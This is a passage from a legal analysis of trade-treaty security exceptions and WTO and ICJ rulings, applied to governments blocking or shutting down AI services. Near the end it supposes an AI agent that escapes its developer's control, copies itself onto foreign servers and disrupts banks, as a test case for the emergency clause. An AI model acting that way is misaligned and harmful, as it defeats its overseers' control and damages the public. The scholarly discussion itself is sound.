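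Djibouti accepted that France had wide discretion but argued that it had to be used reasonably and in good faith. The International Court of Justice (2008) agreed that the discretion was "very considerable" but still subject to good faith, as the performance of every treaty is. In practice, it checked whether the person who refused had the authority to do so under French law and whether the reasons were of a kind the convention allowed. The investigating judge had that authority, and protecting intelligence documents was plainly a security reason. France won on this point, even though the judges remarked that her note did not explain why France could not hand over part of the file.

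France lost on a smaller point, because a separate article of the convention required reasons for any refusal and the French ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". Djibouti learned the reasons later, during the litigation, but that did not cure the breach. Similarly, a government could have a valid exception under the GATS and still breach its duty to inform the services council by staying silent.

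The review in this case was very light, and one judge thought it too light. Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, argued that good faith also requires a state to use its power for the purpose for which the treaty gave it, without improper motives or irrelevant factors. He thought the French judge had failed to meet this standard. She seemed to have held it against Djibouti that one of its officials had ignored a witness summons, which had nothing to do with French security. She also never explained why 25 sensitive documents, about 50 pages in total, justified withholding 35 volumes. Keith insisted that he was questioning only whether France had used its power properly, not its view of its own security.

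Keith's version of good faith would be much harder for a government to satisfy. The June order against Anthropic might pass the Court's test, since Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a risk from foreign military intelligence, which is clearly a security reason. But under Keith's approach, a complainant could cite Lutnick's later remark about "alignment" with US interests and the suspicion that officials were punishing the company over an earlier quarrel.

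As Keith noted, both countries accepted that the power had some limits, so the Court never had to rule on a state's claim to be the sole judge.

In the International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the United States claimed the same wide discretion as France. A 2012 American executive order had frozen the assets of Iran's government and financial institutions, and Iran sued under the 1955 treaty. The United States replied that the order protected its essential security interests against terrorism, arms trafficking and Iran's missile programme. It cited the French case and asked for "substantial deference". The Court answered that, unlike the French convention, the 1955 treaty did not use the verb "consider". The United States therefore had to show that the freeze was necessary, and even if it had some margin of discretion, the Court could not simply accept its assertions.

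The wording of its own executive order hurt the United States' case most. The order's stated reasons were the practices of Iranian banks, weak Iranian rules on money laundering and the resulting risks to the financial system, with no mention of security. Officials drafting an AI shutdown order in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, for instance by justifying it only as consumer protection and calling it a security measure once another government complains.

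The United States also relied on a clause covering the regulation of arms traffic. The Court limited that clause to a state's own arms production and trade, and to arms trade between the two parties. The clause did not cover measures that only indirectly affected the other party's arms business. The GATT's list of security exceptions includes a similar item, so a government that restricts an AI model because the model might one day help a foreign weapons programme should not rely on the arms language.

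The judges disagreed about how closely to review a state's security claim. Judge Sebutinde would have accepted the freeze as necessary for American security, according to the summary of her opinion published by the International Court of Justice (2023). Iwasawa, in *Separate opinion of Judge Iwasawa*, agreed with the result but thought that requiring proportionality or the least restrictive alternative was too strict. He would have asked whether the measure was rational, given the reasonably available alternatives the state knew of at the time. This seems the best test for an AI emergency under a bare "necessary" clause. Officials may have to act within hours on incomplete test results, and it would be unfair to judge them by what researchers discover a year later. They would still have to show that they had considered narrower options, such as suspending one feature.

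### Should tribunals defer completely?

The first argument for complete deference is that a government answers to its population if an attack succeeds, while a tribunal's members bear no comparable responsibility if they underestimate a threat. The United States told the WTO in 2018 that national security issues are "political matters not susceptible for review", according to *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* by Kho, McNamara and colleagues. Russia similarly argued that outside review would interfere in a sovereign state's affairs.

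Review still leaves the decision to the government, however, because a tribunal normally rules long after the event. No WTO panel could have switched Anthropic's models back on during the 18 days of the June order. States also chose to accept these tribunals. Two governments that want to be sole judges of their own security can copy the US-Korea footnote, and its absence from most treaties is a good reason not to read it into them.

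The need for secrecy is a better argument for letting a state judge its own security. Evidence that a model can help build a weapon may itself help someone build one, and it may come from an informant or an intercepted message. The GATT lets a state withhold such information, but the state still has to prove its defence, so it could lose a case it deserved to win.

This is a strong reason to keep review light, but not to abandon it. The French investigating judge described what kind of documents she had and why they mattered without revealing their contents. A government could likewise name the dangerous capability, say who tested it and how, and describe the harm it feared, while keeping the prompts and sources secret.

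Supporters of deference also rely on the text. Kho and colleagues, who oppose the American position, concede that "considers" means something like "believes to be", and that each state may define its own security interests. Ukraine replied at the WTO that a list of circumstances would be pointless if the state invoking the exception had total discretion. That argument works well for the GATT and RCEP, but the CPTPP and the USMCA have no such list, so a complainant under either agreement would have to rely on the obligation of good faith.

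The main objection to complete deference is that a promise means little if the party that made it can cancel it by saying "security". A GATT panel in Geneva faced this problem in 1986, when Nicaragua challenged the American embargo there too. The parties had excluded the security exception from the panel's remit, but according to SUNS (1986), a trade news service, the panel still asked what would follow if only the invoking state could interpret the exception.

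One reply is that states restrain themselves because other states could later use the same excuse against them. This was broadly true for almost seventy years. Van den Bossche and Akpofure found that governments rarely invoked the exception between 1948 and 2016. Then the restraint broke down, and the disputes that followed included complaints about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States defended the tariffs as security measures on the theory that imports were hurting its economy. In 2006, Democrats in the US House of Representatives had already asked what would stop other countries from using a "self-defining" exception to block American exports.

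AI makes it even harder for states to use security exceptions with restraint. A domestic developer may gain millions of users on the day its foreign rival goes offline, and outsiders have trouble checking whether the danger was real. If tribunals deferred completely to a state's judgment of its own security, a government could present industrial policy as an emergency and nobody could challenge it legally.

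For clauses with the word "considers", good-faith review is the most defensible compromise because it lets the state assess the danger but still allows a tribunal to catch a pretext. The European Union proposed a workable version in the Ukraine case (extracted in Weiler and colleagues). Under it, the state would explain why it thought the measure necessary, and the panel would ask whether that view is plausible and whether the measure could protect the security interest. National courts review ministers' discretion in a similar way. Stephan Schill and Briese (2009) looked to the administrative law of Commonwealth countries, the United States, France and Germany for a general standard. WTO panels have also insisted on some power of review.

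### What the wording means for a blocked service

Suppose a ministry orders internet providers to block a foreign AI service after tests show that it helps users break into the control systems of power stations. An equally capable domestic service stays online. The foreign firm's government complains of discrimination, and the ministry invokes the security exception.

The ministry would probably lose under a clause that says only "necessary". The United States still has friendship treaties with this wording, including those with Japan and Germany, though it is uncertain how far they cover a service supplied from abroad. The ministry would have to prove that the danger was real when it acted and that the block was more than useful. The domestic service weakens its case, because blocking one source of help does little to protect the power stations if another stays available. Its case would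 be much stronger if the blocked model could do something no other model could.

Under the GATS, the ministry has more discretion to decide whether the block is necessary, but the block must also fit one of the listed circumstances, most likely an emergency in international relations. The domestic service would still count against the ministry, though mainly as a sign that it wanted to protect a local company and had not acted in good faith.

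Under the CPTPP and the USMCA, a measure does not have to fit a listed circumstance. A ministry would probably win if it recorded a security reason at the time and could plausibly explain why it spared the domestic service, for example because that service's operator had already fixed the fault.

Under RCEP the result depends more on the kind of danger. Power stations are critical infrastructure, so this block fits the list well. A model that helped users commit fraud would not fit that item, so the ministry would have to argue that there was a national emergency. RCEP also bars members from disputing a restriction on cross-border data transfers that another member considers necessary for its essential security interests. A ministry that framed its block as such a restriction would therefore have a very strong position.

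Under the US-Korea footnote, the ministry wins by invoking the clause, even if its motive was to help the domestic company. But a complaining government can often choose which treaty to sue under. South Korea and the United States are both WTO members, so either could bring its complaint under the GATS, where the footnote does not apply.

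## How have WTO panels read the security exception?

If a government invoked the GATS security exception to defend blocking an AI service, a WTO panel would decide whether the exception applied. Between 2019 and 2022, panels ruled on security defences from Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Each held that a state may largely decide for itself whether a measure is necessary, but that the panel decides whether there was a war or other emergency in international relations. Russia won its case, Saudi Arabia won on one measure and lost on another, and the United States lost every time.

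None of these rulings concerned services, but the panel in the Saudi case treated an earlier ruling on the GATT as a guide to the matching clause in TRIPS. A panel hearing a GATS case would very probably do the same.

### Russia's limits on Ukrainian freight

The first panel ruling on the security exception, *Russia* (2019), concerned freight from Ukraine that crossed Russia on its way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. In November 2014 Russia restricted the transit of sanctioned goods through Belarus. From 2016 it made the Ukrainian freight detour through Belarus and pass extra checks. It also banned the transit of some goods, including food covered by its own sanctions, unless Kazakhstan or the Kyrgyz Republic obtained an exemption.

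The panel examined the security exception before it considered whether Russia had broken any rule. Under the general exceptions, which cover aims such as public health, a panel normally finds a breach first and then asks whether a less restrictive measure would have worked. The panel thought the security exception did not require it to consider less restrictive measures. It added, in case of an appeal, that Ukraine would have had a prima facie case against the restrictions in normal times.

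The main dispute was whether the words "which it considers" apply only to the necessity of a measure or also to the choice of security interests. Russia argued for a still wider reading, under which the state would also decide whether an emergency existed. The panel rejected this because, as Ukraine had argued, it would make the list of circumstances pointless. An outsider can also assess, as a matter of fact, whether a war is under way and whether a state acted during it.

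The panel concluded that invoking the exception was not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny", and the record of the 1947 negotiations supported this conclusion. The Dutch delegate had feared "a very big loophole" that would let a country protect its farmers on the grounds that some peace treaties were still unsigned and it might need the food. The American delegate, whose government had proposed the clause, replied that an exception for anything a member called security "would permit anything under the sun". He wanted some latitude for real security measures, but not for commercial measures "under the guise of security".

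The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit described an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes, even serious ones, do not qualify unless they raise military, defence or public-order concerns.

Russia was vague about its emergency. It referred to events in 2014, then asked the panel a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, a border that country no longer controlled, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched reality, Russia's representative pointed to a report by Ukraine that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. Ukraine complained that it was still "in the dark" about which emergency Russia meant.

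The panel thought it was clear enough that the situation was an emergency, because the UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that it involved armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. Russia imposed all the restrictions after the crisis began, so it had acted "in time of" the emergency.

The panel also held that it did not matter who was responsible for the conflict. Russia could therefore rely on an emergency that much of the world blamed on Russia. The customary necessity defence is stricter, because a state that contributed to the danger cannot invoke it.

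### What the panel left to Russia

The panel held that each state may generally define its own essential security interests, because threats depend on a country's situation and change over time. But the state must do so in good faith, and it cannot relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest to escape its trade obligations. It must also describe the interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine. A state with fighting on its border has to explain very little, but the further the emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more the state has to explain.

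Russia never expressly named the interest it was protecting, but the panel found Russia's account "minimally satisfactory" because the threat to the security of its border was obvious.

Good faith also requires some connection between the measure and the interest. The panel applied a lenient test, asking only whether the restrictions were too remote from the emergency for Russia to have plausibly adopted them for its security. Ukraine argued that Russia was instead punishing it for choosing economic integration with the European Union over Russia's trade bloc. Ukraine's evidence showed that the 2016 restrictions were an immediate response to its new trade deal with the EU. But the panel called this only a partial explanation, because the dispute over Europe was closely tied to the conflict.

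A commercial or political motive doesn't necessarily defeat the exception if the government also has a plausible security motive. That would help a government whose AI shutdown happened to benefit a domestic developer.

Once the restrictions had passed the plausibility test, Russia alone could judge whether they were necessary. The panel did not ask, for instance, whether customs inspections would have worked as well as a detour of hundreds of kilometres. It also did not matter that some trade still crossed parts of the border.

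Russia won because its emergency was so close to war that the panel demanded very little else. In a less obvious crisis, a state that explained itself as badly as Russia did would probably lose.

### Why Saudi Arabia won on one measure and lost on another

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Two months later a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ began retransmitting sports coverage to which the Qatari company beIN held rights. Qatar brought a complaint under TRIPS, alleging that Saudi measures had prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to enforce its rights and that Saudi authorities had failed to prosecute beoutQ.

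The WTO panel in this case turned the reasoning of the Russian ruling into four questions:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the state act during it?
3. Did the state describe its essential security interests well enough for the panel to look for a link with the measure?
4. Was the measure so remote from the emergency that it is implausible that the state considered it necessary to protect those interests?

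Saudi Arabia refused to deal with Qatar directly, even in the litigation, and said that the panel should stop once Saudi Arabia had invoked the exception. It also said that, for most of the acts Qatar complained about, it was not claiming that they were measures it considered necessary for its security. Qatar argued that this conceded the case. The panel nevertheless read the defence as covering the whole dispute, partly because Saudi Arabia denied that some of the acts had happened.

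The panel found that the complete break in relations and the accusations of terrorism amounted to an emergency, without deciding whether the accusations were true. Qatar and Japan had objected that it would be circular to let a state create an emergency by cutting ties and then use that emergency to justify cutting them. The panel avoided this problem because Qatar was challenging other measures, not the break itself. An AI shutdown that itself caused a diplomatic crisis would raise the objection directly.

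Saudi Arabia had described its interest as protection from "the dangers of terrorism and extremism". Qatar called this too vague, but the panel said the requirement to state an interest was not particularly onerous. The requirement exists so that the panel can compare the measure with the stated interest.

That comparison decided the case. Saudi Arabia had barred Qataris from entering the country and ordered those already there to leave, so it was plausible that it would also stop Saudi law firms from dealing with a Qatari company. But Saudi prosecutors could have acted against beoutQ's piracy without any contact with Qatar, and they already had evidence from other rights holders it harmed, including UEFA and BBC Studios. Brazil told the panel it could not see how leaving such an operation alone could benefit any country's security, and the panel found it implausible that the failure to prosecute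 was connected to Saudi Arabia's security.

The United Arab Emirates had argued that the panel should judge the break in relations as a whole rather than "parse out the individual measures". The panel tested each measure separately, though it used the wider policy to explain the one it accepted. Similarly, a government that blocked a foreign AI service and also stopped protecting the developer's copyrights would have to connect each step to the danger.

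The plausibility test is therefore weak, but a state can fail it. The test works best against measures that do nothing for their stated purpose, and much less well against those that help security a little and a local company a great deal.

### How grave does an emergency have to be?

In December 2022, panels ruled against the United States in two further sets of disputes (dates from the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *If I were an Appellate Body*, 2023). In the reports of 9 December, they rejected its security defence of its 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs, which China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye had challenged. The United States pointed to global excess capacity for making the two metals, but the panels did not accept that this had caused international tension grave enough to be an emergency. The defence therefore failed at the first of the four questions.

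The WTO's *United States* (2022), a panel ruling of 21 December, is more informative about what counts as an emergency. After China imposed a national security law in Hong Kong in 2020, the US president declared a national emergency and ended Hong Kong's separate treatment under several American laws. Among other effects, goods made in Hong Kong had to be labelled as coming from China. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that this broke the GATT's rules on origin marks, and the panel agreed.

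On the security defence, the panel compared the three official versions of the treaty. Where the English text has "emergency in international relations", the French and Spanish texts refer to grave international tension. The panel concluded that the situation must be "of the utmost gravity", meaning that relations between states have broken down or nearly broken down. It described a scale from friendly relations to complete breakdown. Most political disputes, even quite serious ones, are too far from breakdown to qualify.

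The panel differed from the earlier ones on two points. It expected an emergency to normally involve military or defence matters but did not require this. It also said more explicitly that the emergency need not start in the invoking state's own territory or in its relations with the complaining state. The United States had given an example of such an emergency in 1947, when it recalled the strict trade controls it needed before entering the Second World War.

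The United States presented a lot of evidence. It had suspended or ended extradition and police cooperation with Hong Kong and imposed sanctions on people involved in the crackdown. Twenty-one governments signed a statement condemning attacks on the press there, though only in 2022, more than a year after the labelling rule. Canada shared the American concerns, and the European Union told the panel that there were significant signs of an emergency.

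But much of the relationship had continued. The two sides still had agreements on tax, parcel delivery and air services. Congress had expressly excluded import restrictions from one set of sanctions. Hong Kong said American customs officers still treated its goods as Hong Kong goods when calculating duties. The panel accepted that the United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but found that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", as the South China Morning Post reported. The panel formally concluded that the defence failed because the United States had not demonstrated an emergency (WTO, 2022).

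A government therefore cannot satisfy the exception just by declaring a national emergency. The panel looked at how far events in Hong Kong had damaged relations between states, and expressly declined to focus on the events themselves. This makes the exception harder to invoke for a state facing a danger that no other state has caused.

Under this approach, restraint can also weaken a state's case. Saudi Arabia cut every tie with Qatar, and the panel treated this as strong evidence of an emergency. The United States kept cooperating with Hong Kong where it could, and the panel in that case weighed this as a sign that relations had not broken down. This gives governments a bad incentive, because a complete rupture is easier to defend than a limited response. The panel in the Hong Kong case would answer that states usually manage serious quarrels within the law, and that the exception is for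 the rare times when they cannot.

| Measure | Was there an emergency? | Was the link to security plausible? | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's transit restrictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi measures that kept beIN from hiring lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saudi failure to prosecute beoutQ | Yes | No | No |
| US steel and aluminium tariffs | No | Not decided | No |
| US labelling rule for Hong Kong goods | No | Not decided | No |

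### The American reply

The United States rejected the Hong Kong ruling at once. A spokesman said the country did "not intend to remove the marking requirement" and would not cede its judgment on essential security to the WTO, according to The Spokesman-Review.

The United States starts its legal argument from the text. The *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2022), the Office of the US Trade Representative's summary of the US case, stresses that "nothing" in the GATT prevents a member from taking "any action" that "it considers necessary". The panel in the Russian case acknowledged that the grammar alone allowed this reading, but rejected it because the exception lists the circumstances in which it applies.

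The United States has since tried to change the rule by agreement. In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, USTR wrote that every country has a "sovereign right" to protect its essential security interests, and that WTO members had understood such judgments to belong to "governments and not adjudicators". It also repeated the long-standing American argument that such questions are political. Some members had compared the American position to letting countries declare themselves "developing" to claim special treatment. USTR replied that development can be measured, while only a state can say on behalf of its society what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it considers necessary to protect them.

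In March 2026 the United States proposed that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exceptions in the GATT, the GATS and TRIPS. The proposal was for discussion at and after the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Under this interpretation, each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances existed. A panel would not review the defence, and its report would only "note the invocation". The United States argued that litigation over essential security is "futile" because no member "would or should be expected to withdraw" a measure it considers necessary for its security.

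The historical part of this argument is weak. The American delegate said in 1947 that a country at war must be able to determine its own security interests, but he also explained that the clause limited the circumstances in which a country could invoke it, to prevent abuse. The current proposal would remove that limit. The paper also points to bilateral and regional agreements that leave security decisions to governments, but the GATT has no equivalent of the footnote in the US-Korea agreement.

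A stronger objection to panel review is that it is futile, because the United States has shown that a powerful member can lose a case and keep its measures in place. But many states comply with rulings they dislike, and rulings help other governments judge which security claims are credible. If panels could only note that a state had invoked the exception, a state with a well-documented emergency would get the same one-line report as a state protecting its carmakers.

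The proposal would also be hard to adopt, because the agreement that set up the WTO requires the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 of the 166, for an authoritative interpretation. Members also may not use an interpretation to get around the separate rules for amending the treaties, and opponents could fairly argue that cancelling the effect of the list amounts to an amendment.

Most governments that took a position in the litigation opposed the American reading. According to the WTO report, Brazil, Canada, the European Union and Japan told the panel in the Saudi case that it should determine objectively whether an emergency existed. So did Russia, which had argued the opposite when it was the defendant. Only Bahrain sided with the United States. These positions are not promising for Washington, although governments with new security measures of their own to defend may have changed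 their minds since.

### Compensation without a breach

A complaining government can also bring a "non-violation" complaint, which does not require a panel to judge anyone's security. The government accepts for the sake of argument that the other state broke no rule, but says that the measure took away a benefit the complainant could reasonably have expected from the treaty. If the complainant wins, the other state may keep the measure, but the two governments are supposed to negotiate an adjustment, such as better access to some other market. If they cannot agree, the complainant may eventually be able to withdraw benefits of similar value.

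The idea dates from the negotiations that produced the security exception. In 1947, Australia asked whether security measures would be open to complaint. The American delegate replied that nobody could call a measure under the exception a violation, but that an affected member should still be able to seek "redress of some kind".

The Biden administration revived this idea in a December 2024 paper, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*. The paper called a non-violation complaint "the appropriate response" to a security measure because it allows rebalancing without interfering in a state's assessment of its own security. It is unclear from the March 2026 proposal whether the Trump administration still agrees. Under that proposal, a panel could only note the invocation "in any dispute" in which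 a member relies on the exception. Read literally, this could block non-violation complaints too.

This compromise is attractive for an emergency AI shutdown. The government could keep a dangerous system offline without revealing secret test results, and the foreign state would get some compensation for its lost trade. Having to provide that compensation should also discourage some false security claims.

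However, non-violation complaints have rarely succeeded. Under the GATS, the complainant must identify a specific commitment the other state made on the service and show what benefit it could reasonably have expected from that commitment. The state that blocked the service could reply that nobody negotiating access for data processing in the 1990s expected that access to cover a system that can hack into a power station. A complaint about an ordinary commercial model that officials blocked by mistake would have a better chance.

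### What a ruling is worth without an Appellate Body

WTO members normally adopt a panel report almost automatically, because only a consensus against it can block adoption. Adoption makes the ruling binding and allows the WTO to authorise retaliation if the loser does not comply. But the loser can appeal first, and members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is over.

Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to take new appeals. A losing government can still file an appeal, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void", and the panel's report cannot be adopted while that appeal is pending.

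Saudi Arabia appealed the panel report on its intellectual property measures in July 2020, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). Saudi Arabia and Qatar later ended the dispute while the appeal was still pending. The United States appealed the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong reports in January 2023. Of these rulings, WTO members have adopted only the one on Russia's transit restrictions, which Russia won. No state has yet been legally bound under WTO rules to withdraw a measure because its security defence failed.

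An unadopted report is not binding, but it still has some influence. The panel in the Hong Kong case discussed the Saudi report at length, and later panels will probably treat all of these rulings as guidance. A government can also use a favourable report in negotiations or to justify its own response. The European Union changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases.

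Some members have also built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Its participants agree to send appeals in disputes among themselves to binding arbitration. They include the European Union, China, Japan, Canada, Australia, Brazil and, since 2025, the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The EU could therefore obtain a final ruling on China's security defence if China blocked a European AI service, whereas the United States could prevent a final ruling in a similar case by appealing.

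Even a binding ruling would do little about a short shutdown. A state that loses a WTO case generally has to bring its measures into line with the rules but does not have to pay for the trade it has already stopped. An order as short as the one against Anthropic would probably be over before the complainant could ask for a panel, because the two governments normally spend up to 60 days in consultations first.

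## Would a dangerous AI system count as an "emergency in international relations"?

A dangerous AI system would usually not count as an emergency in international relations, because WTO panels have looked for a crisis between states, and a system can be extremely dangerous while the governments concerned stay on good terms. A state that shuts one down has a reasonable chance under the emergency clause only if another government is responsible for the danger or refuses to help contain it, or if a grave conflict is already under way and the system makes it worse. The clauses on nuclear materials and military supplies do not require an emergency, but few AI shutdowns fit them.

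A government should choose its clause early. In the dispute over Hong Kong's labels, the United States did not say which clause it was relying on until its second written submission, according to the WTO panel report. The panel held that a state invoking the exception must identify the clause, because otherwise a panel would have nothing specific to review.

### Arms and military supplies

The GATT's military-supply clause covers arms, "implements of war" and other goods that supply a military establishment. The panel in the Hong Kong case noted that this clause, unlike the emergency clause, does not depend on how grave the situation is. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, builds on that remark to assess the American controls on advanced chips bound for China.

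China complained about those controls at the WTO in December 2022, but the case has not reached a panel. Jaffe expects the United States to show a security interest, and a plausible link between that interest and the controls, without much difficulty. An emergency would be the hardest to show. In the steel and aluminium cases, general concerns about military supply did not amount to an emergency, even combined with a wish to keep enough metal for critical infrastructure. Jaffe therefore thinks the United States should rely on the military-supply clause as well.

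No WTO panel has applied that clause, so Jaffe borrows a test that the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda proposed in 2021. The test depends on how likely the restricted item is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive and widely used it is, and whether the invoking country faces military tension. A chip made to military specifications might be an implement of war, but an ordinary high-grade chip would qualify only if someone was obtaining it to supply a military. Jaffe cites a Reuters report that China's military had acquired Nvidia chips despite the American ban, but still considers the outcome uncertain.

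The clause has always been hard to limit. In 1949, Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls, arguing that they went beyond war material. An American official had said the controls were meant to limit goods that would add to "military potential", and Czechoslovakia objected that this could cover practically everything. The other GATT members rejected the complaint but never explained the clause's limits.

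Under Ikeda's test, there would be a strong case that a system built for a military to break into enemy networks is an implement of war. Garg similarly suggests in *The National Security Exception in International Trade and Cybersecurity* that the concept of arms could evolve as warfare becomes digital. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking is more like the ordinary high-grade chip. Its hacking ability has obvious military value, but most customers use the model to write emails and software. The state would need evidence that a particular military was using the model or trying to get it.

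Officials may fear that a terrorist cell will use a model to help design biological or chemical weapons. The clause would not help in that case, because a terrorist cell is not a military establishment. The danger would have to come from a state's armed forces.

Jaffe's argument is also about goods, while most people use an AI model as a service. The matching GATS clause covers only services supplied, directly or indirectly, for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment. A company that sells a chatbot to the public is not doing so to provision an army, even if some military officers subscribe. The state could rely on the word "indirectly" if it had evidence that a front company was buying access for a foreign military. If a company shipped the model weights abroad on a disk, the wider GATT clause would apply.

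The clause is of little use to a state that blocks a foreign service such as a chatbot for schools and shops, because the service doesn't supply an army. If the service passed its users' prompts to a foreign military, the blocking state could argue that it indirectly provisioned that military. Shang and Du's *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* describes a Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion" that promotes data-sharing between companies and the government. The blocking state would have to show that supplying the military was a purpose of the service and not merely something that might happen.

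### Nuclear materials and the UN Charter

An AI model is not one of the materials the nuclear clause covers. A state could at most argue that shutting down a model "relates to" uranium because the model can help someone enrich it or design a bomb. But the panel in the Russian case suggested that those words require a connection between the measure and its aim, and a general-purpose model has many uses unrelated to uranium. The clause also doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

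Garg reports a view that states could use it for measures that protect nuclear facilities from cyberattack. That is plausible for a narrow order, such as one keeping an AI service out of an enrichment plant's control systems, but not for a nationwide block.

The exception's last paragraph, on duties under the UN Charter, would protect a shutdown that the Security Council had ordered, but is unlikely to help without such an order. Shang and Du explore a wider argument, that protecting human rights also serves international peace under the Charter. That argument might support restrictions on surveillance technology, but it has little to do with a model that hacks into power stations.

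### Does a hostile state have to be behind the danger?

The 2019 ruling on Russia's transit restrictions could be read to cover a danger that no state had caused. The panel's description of an emergency included "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state", whatever its source. Shang and Du point out that the panel also counted fighting between a government and private armed groups as an emergency. By the same reasoning, an AI system that blacked out several cities might create one too.

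The Hong Kong ruling removed much of that room. The United States had proposed a loose definition of an emergency as an unexpected situation of danger or conflict that concerned political or economic contact between nations and needed urgent attention. A sudden cross-border AI failure would probably have met that definition. The panel instead emphasised the word "in", reasoning that the emergency must occur in the relations between states or other participants, such as international organisations, and must directly concern those relations. It required a breakdown in those relations but did not say how long the breakdown must last, so a crisis of a few days might still qualify.

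This approach suits a system that a foreign government misuses, because the dispute is between states from the beginning. Shang and Du argue that trade sanctions over another state's use of AI can satisfy the emergency clause if the situation is serious enough. They use the Russian case to list evidence that would help: international concern, public recognition by governments, a situation that has lasted for some time, and sanctions by other countries.

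Their main example was the situation in Hong Kong, which they thought was likely to be serious enough, but the 2022 panel found that it was not. AI-assisted spying or election interference would therefore probably fall short, unless it led to a rupture between the governments. Garg reports that even the systematic theft of digital companies' trade secrets would probably not be enough. An AI-assisted attack that killed people or disabled a national power grid would probably be enough if governments then expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions.

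A system that escapes its developer's control is a harder case. Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto servers in several countries and disrupts their banks. If the governments share evidence and remove the copies together, their relations may even improve. Under the Hong Kong approach, there would then be no emergency, however much damage the agent did. There could be one if the developer's government denied the problem and protected the company, or if states began cutting network links with each other, but the legal emergency would be the dispute between states rather than the system itself.

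If a model could cause great harm but has not yet done so, the state has an even weaker case that an emergency exists. Oke (2021), in *COVID-19, Pandemics, and the National Security Exception in the TRIPS Agreement*, recalls an early argument that could help. In 1961, Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods over Portugal's conduct in Angola by arguing that a potential danger can threaten a country's security as well as an actual one. That is a sensible view of security interests, but Ghana also claimed that Portugal's policy had already led to an emergency between Portugal and African states. A worrying laboratory test result does not establish that kind of emergency between states.

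The state can rely on an emergency that AI did not cause. A country at war could shut down a model because the enemy might use it against hospitals or air defences, even if nobody had yet done so. But it would have to connect the shutdown to that war, so it could not use a conflict with one neighbour to justify blocking a harmless translation service from another neighbour.

### How far the pandemic argument carries

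COVID-19 is the closest analogy to an escaped AI system, because the danger crossed borders without an army or government directing it. In 2020, governments considered overriding patents so that more companies could make vaccines and medicines. *The TRIPS Agreement Article 73 Security Exceptions and the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Abbott, 2020) argued that the agreement's security exception allowed them to do so.

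Abbott relied largely on official statements to show that COVID-19 was an emergency. The World Health Organization had declared an international public health emergency on 30 January 2020, and on 1 July the UN Security Council stated that the pandemic was likely to endanger international peace and security. Abbott also pointed to the pandemic's effects on relations between states, including the fall in trade and travel and the competition for scarce medicines. In his view, international relations include the movement of people, trade and finance as well as political and territorial conflict.

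Abbott's legal standard is weaker than his evidence. He read the panels as owing some deference to a state that declares an emergency, but they had insisted on deciding for themselves whether an emergency existed.

Other lawyers were more cautious. Oke thought the Russian ruling tied emergencies closely to armed conflict, and that a pandemic might count as one for a state only if it had damaged that state's ability to maintain law and order. Beyleveld (2022), in *The WTO TRIPS Waiver and Essential Security Rights in 2022*, noted that the panels had never explained what "law and public order interests" were, and suggested looking at how a government had behaved. South Africa had declared a national disaster rather than a constitutional state of emergency, which weakened its case, but it had imposed curfews and sent out the police and sometimes the army to enforce the rules.

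No panel ruled on the argument. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked WTO members to waive parts of TRIPS. Their proposal did not directly mention security. Beyleveld thought a waiver gave more legal certainty and was less likely to provoke retaliation, but he wondered whether the governments were asking for permission they did not need.

For AI, the analogy helps most after a large incident has hurt people in several countries. Beyleveld's point about conduct is especially useful here, because a government that activates its emergency plans, deploys troops to guard power stations and asks the Security Council to meet will have a much better case than one that only blocks a foreign company's website.

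The pandemic analogy gives little support for shutting down a model that has not harmed anyone, because COVID-19 was already causing deaths, border closures and export bans around the world by the time Abbott wrote. No established counterpart to the WHO can declare an international AI emergency, so the state would have to assemble the evidence itself. All three lawyers also wrote before the Hong Kong ruling. Today they would have to show that the pandemic had brought relations between states close to breakdown, which is much harder than showing it was a global disaster.

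### What the cybersecurity debate adds

Arguments over cybersecurity measures are a better guide to AI systems that people misuse. Garg presents both sides. Supporters of a broad reading rely on the freedom panels give each state to define its security interests. A state under armed attack could, for instance, ban foreign digital services to reduce the risk of cyberattacks on its infrastructure.

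The main objection is that a state must act "in time of" an emergency, while cyber threats are permanent and can come from any country with an internet connection. Governments therefore adopt standing precautions that do not correspond to any particular crisis. Some writers would let a measure continue indefinitely because nobody knows when the next attack will come, but this would leave "in time of" with little meaning.

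An emergency AI shutdown is easier to defend here than a standing cybersecurity rule. An order that begins after an attack and ends when engineers have fixed the fault is clearly connected in time to the crisis, unlike a ban on all foreign models above a certain level of ability. But a shutdown can become a standing rule if officials leave it in place for years after the danger has passed.

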